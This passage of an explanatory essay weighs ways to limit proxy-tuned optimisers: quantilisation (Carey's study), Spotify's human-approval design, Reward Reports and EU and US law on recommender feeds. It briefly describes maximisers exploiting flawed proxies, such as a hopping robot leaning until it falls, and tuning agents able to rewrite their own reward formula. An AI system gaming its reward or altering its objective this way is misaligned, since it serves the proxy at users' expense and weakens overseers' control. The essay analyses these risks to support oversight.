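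The quantiliser usually picks a lower-scoring design. If the 1,000 proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the top 10% average about 1.75, so the quantiliser gives up nearly half of the apparent gain. The pool also has to contain fairly few degenerate sketches. If 5% of the sketches are degenerate and all of those score highly, they make up half of the top tenth. The protection also weakens with repeated use. A tuner that draws a new design every week from the pool with one bad sketch has a 41% chance of choosing that sketch at least once in a year. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

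Limiting harm also doesn't guarantee improvement. For a quantiliser that uses the top 10%, χ² is always 9. If scores follow a bell curve, the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true gain only if r is above about 0.81.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The quantilisers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations. They beat ordinary maximisers on all three tasks because the maximisers exploited the proxies. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. But plain imitation of all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilisation on two of the three tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the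 baselines is therefore true of maximising but not of imitation.

Carey also shows that quantilisation has the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how much the proxy can undervalue a design. Otherwise, most of the pool's value may lie in designs with low proxy scores, which the quantiliser discards. Engagement can badly undervalue good designs. For example, a quantiliser that ranked search engines by number of queries would discard one that answers questions on the first query.

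No one seems to have published a trial of quantilisation on a product tuned for engagement. A trial would be easy to run, since an A/B testing system already assigns designs at random. But a product manager might find it hard to justify launching a design that ranked well below the best.

### Human approval

The most familiar limit is to let software search and have a person decide what ships. Spotify has built this into Confidence, the testing product it sells. As of July 2026, Confidence deliberately leaves out bandit algorithms for product experiments, for these reasons:

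- *Side effects.* A product decision involves several metrics, and a bandit raises one while "remaining blind to everything else". It can send more users to a version that is harming something outside its reward.
- *Size of the effect.* Teams need to know how much better a version is, how certain that is and for which users, in order to plan what to build next. A bandit gives up some of that precision to send more users to the leading version.
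- *Later analysis.* The traffic split changes during a bandit experiment, so standard confidence intervals don't apply.

In Confidence, Spotify's experimentation platform, a person reviews any experiment that improves its main metric but harms a guardrail metric. Spotify still recommends bandits where feedback is fast, mistakes are easy to reverse and nobody needs a precise estimate.

The first reason is the important one here, but Spotify overstates it slightly by saying that bandits have no concept of guardrails. LinkedIn's tuner used a form of Thompson sampling, a bandit method, with limits on two other metrics. Spotify also says that in 15 years of experiments, tuning a single metric has found a local maximum "while something unmeasured quietly declines". That is plausible, but the page gives no figures, and the company is explaining why its own product lacks a feature. A fixed A/B test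 wouldn't reveal the decline either if nobody measured it.

Requiring a reviewer's approval has the same gap. A reviewer who sees only that play time rose by 34%, with no significant harm to any guardrail, has the same information as the tuner and will probably reach the same decision. Lomas and colleagues wanted people to check that the metric is the right one. To do that, the reviewer needs evidence that the tuner didn't have, such as a playtest or a learning test.

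It also matters which earlier version a reviewer compares each new one with. Suppose a target extends 5% of the line to either side, and each new winner makes it a tenth larger. No single step looks alarming compared with the previous version. But after 15 approvals the target extends almost 21% to either side, and a reviewer comparing that version with the original would surely question the change.

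Reviewers also have limited time. At the pace of YouTube's agents, reviewing each experiment for half an hour would take about 50 hours a week. A team could instead review only designs about to launch, or only large departures from an approved design.

### Reward Reports

Internal approval doesn't help anyone outside the company to object. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports partly for that purpose. They modelled them on "model cards" and "datasheets", which are standard summaries of a machine-learning model or a data set. A Reward Report would record:

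- what kinds of feedback the system uses;
- which metrics the designers considered;
- why they thought the actions, observations and rewards were appropriate;
- what would cause them to revise the report after launch.

A report on the number-line game might state that the tuner maximises play time, that the studio considered a learning test but rejected it as too slow, and that it will reconsider if teachers report a problem. Before any child played the game, a teacher could object to the studio's decision to reject the learning test.

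Gilbert and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind but wanted the reports to apply more widely. They describe a company that repeatedly adjusts its algorithms by hand as doing "human-driven RL". That would include the years when Facebook's staff set reaction weights. They intend the reports for trade regulators, standards agencies, and civil-society groups that look for unexpected effects. In safety-critical fields, they would make the reports part of continuous outside monitoring and have algorithm designers certified much as civil engineers are.

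The proposal has practical problems. YouTube's agents can rewrite the formula for the training reward, so a yearly report would soon be out of date unless software logged each change. Publishing exact weights would help people game the feed. A company could also list "long-term user value" as its objective and reveal nothing. And a report describes what designers intended, so it would need to include results for users before anyone could tell whether the tuning had gone wrong.

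### Legal limits

Gilbert and colleagues look to antitrust, liability and administrative law for ways to enforce such limits. In a negligence case, for example, a court often has to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, and a dated report would show which risks the designers had considered. The report's use as evidence could tempt a company to record as few risks as possible, unless the law required the report and penalised omissions.

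European Union law already requires some disclosure. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their design every year, pay for independent audits, and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These duties come close to a Reward Report, but "main parameters" can be much vaguer than a list of weights and ranges. A feed without profiling can still be tuned for engagement by showing everyone whatever keeps the average person scrolling.

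In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged California's law in court on free-speech grounds. Both laws define such a feed mainly by whether it uses information about the user to select or rank posts, regardless of the ranking's objective. The restriction could therefore cover a personalised feed tuned for learning, but it would not cover a maths game that gives every child the same enormous target.
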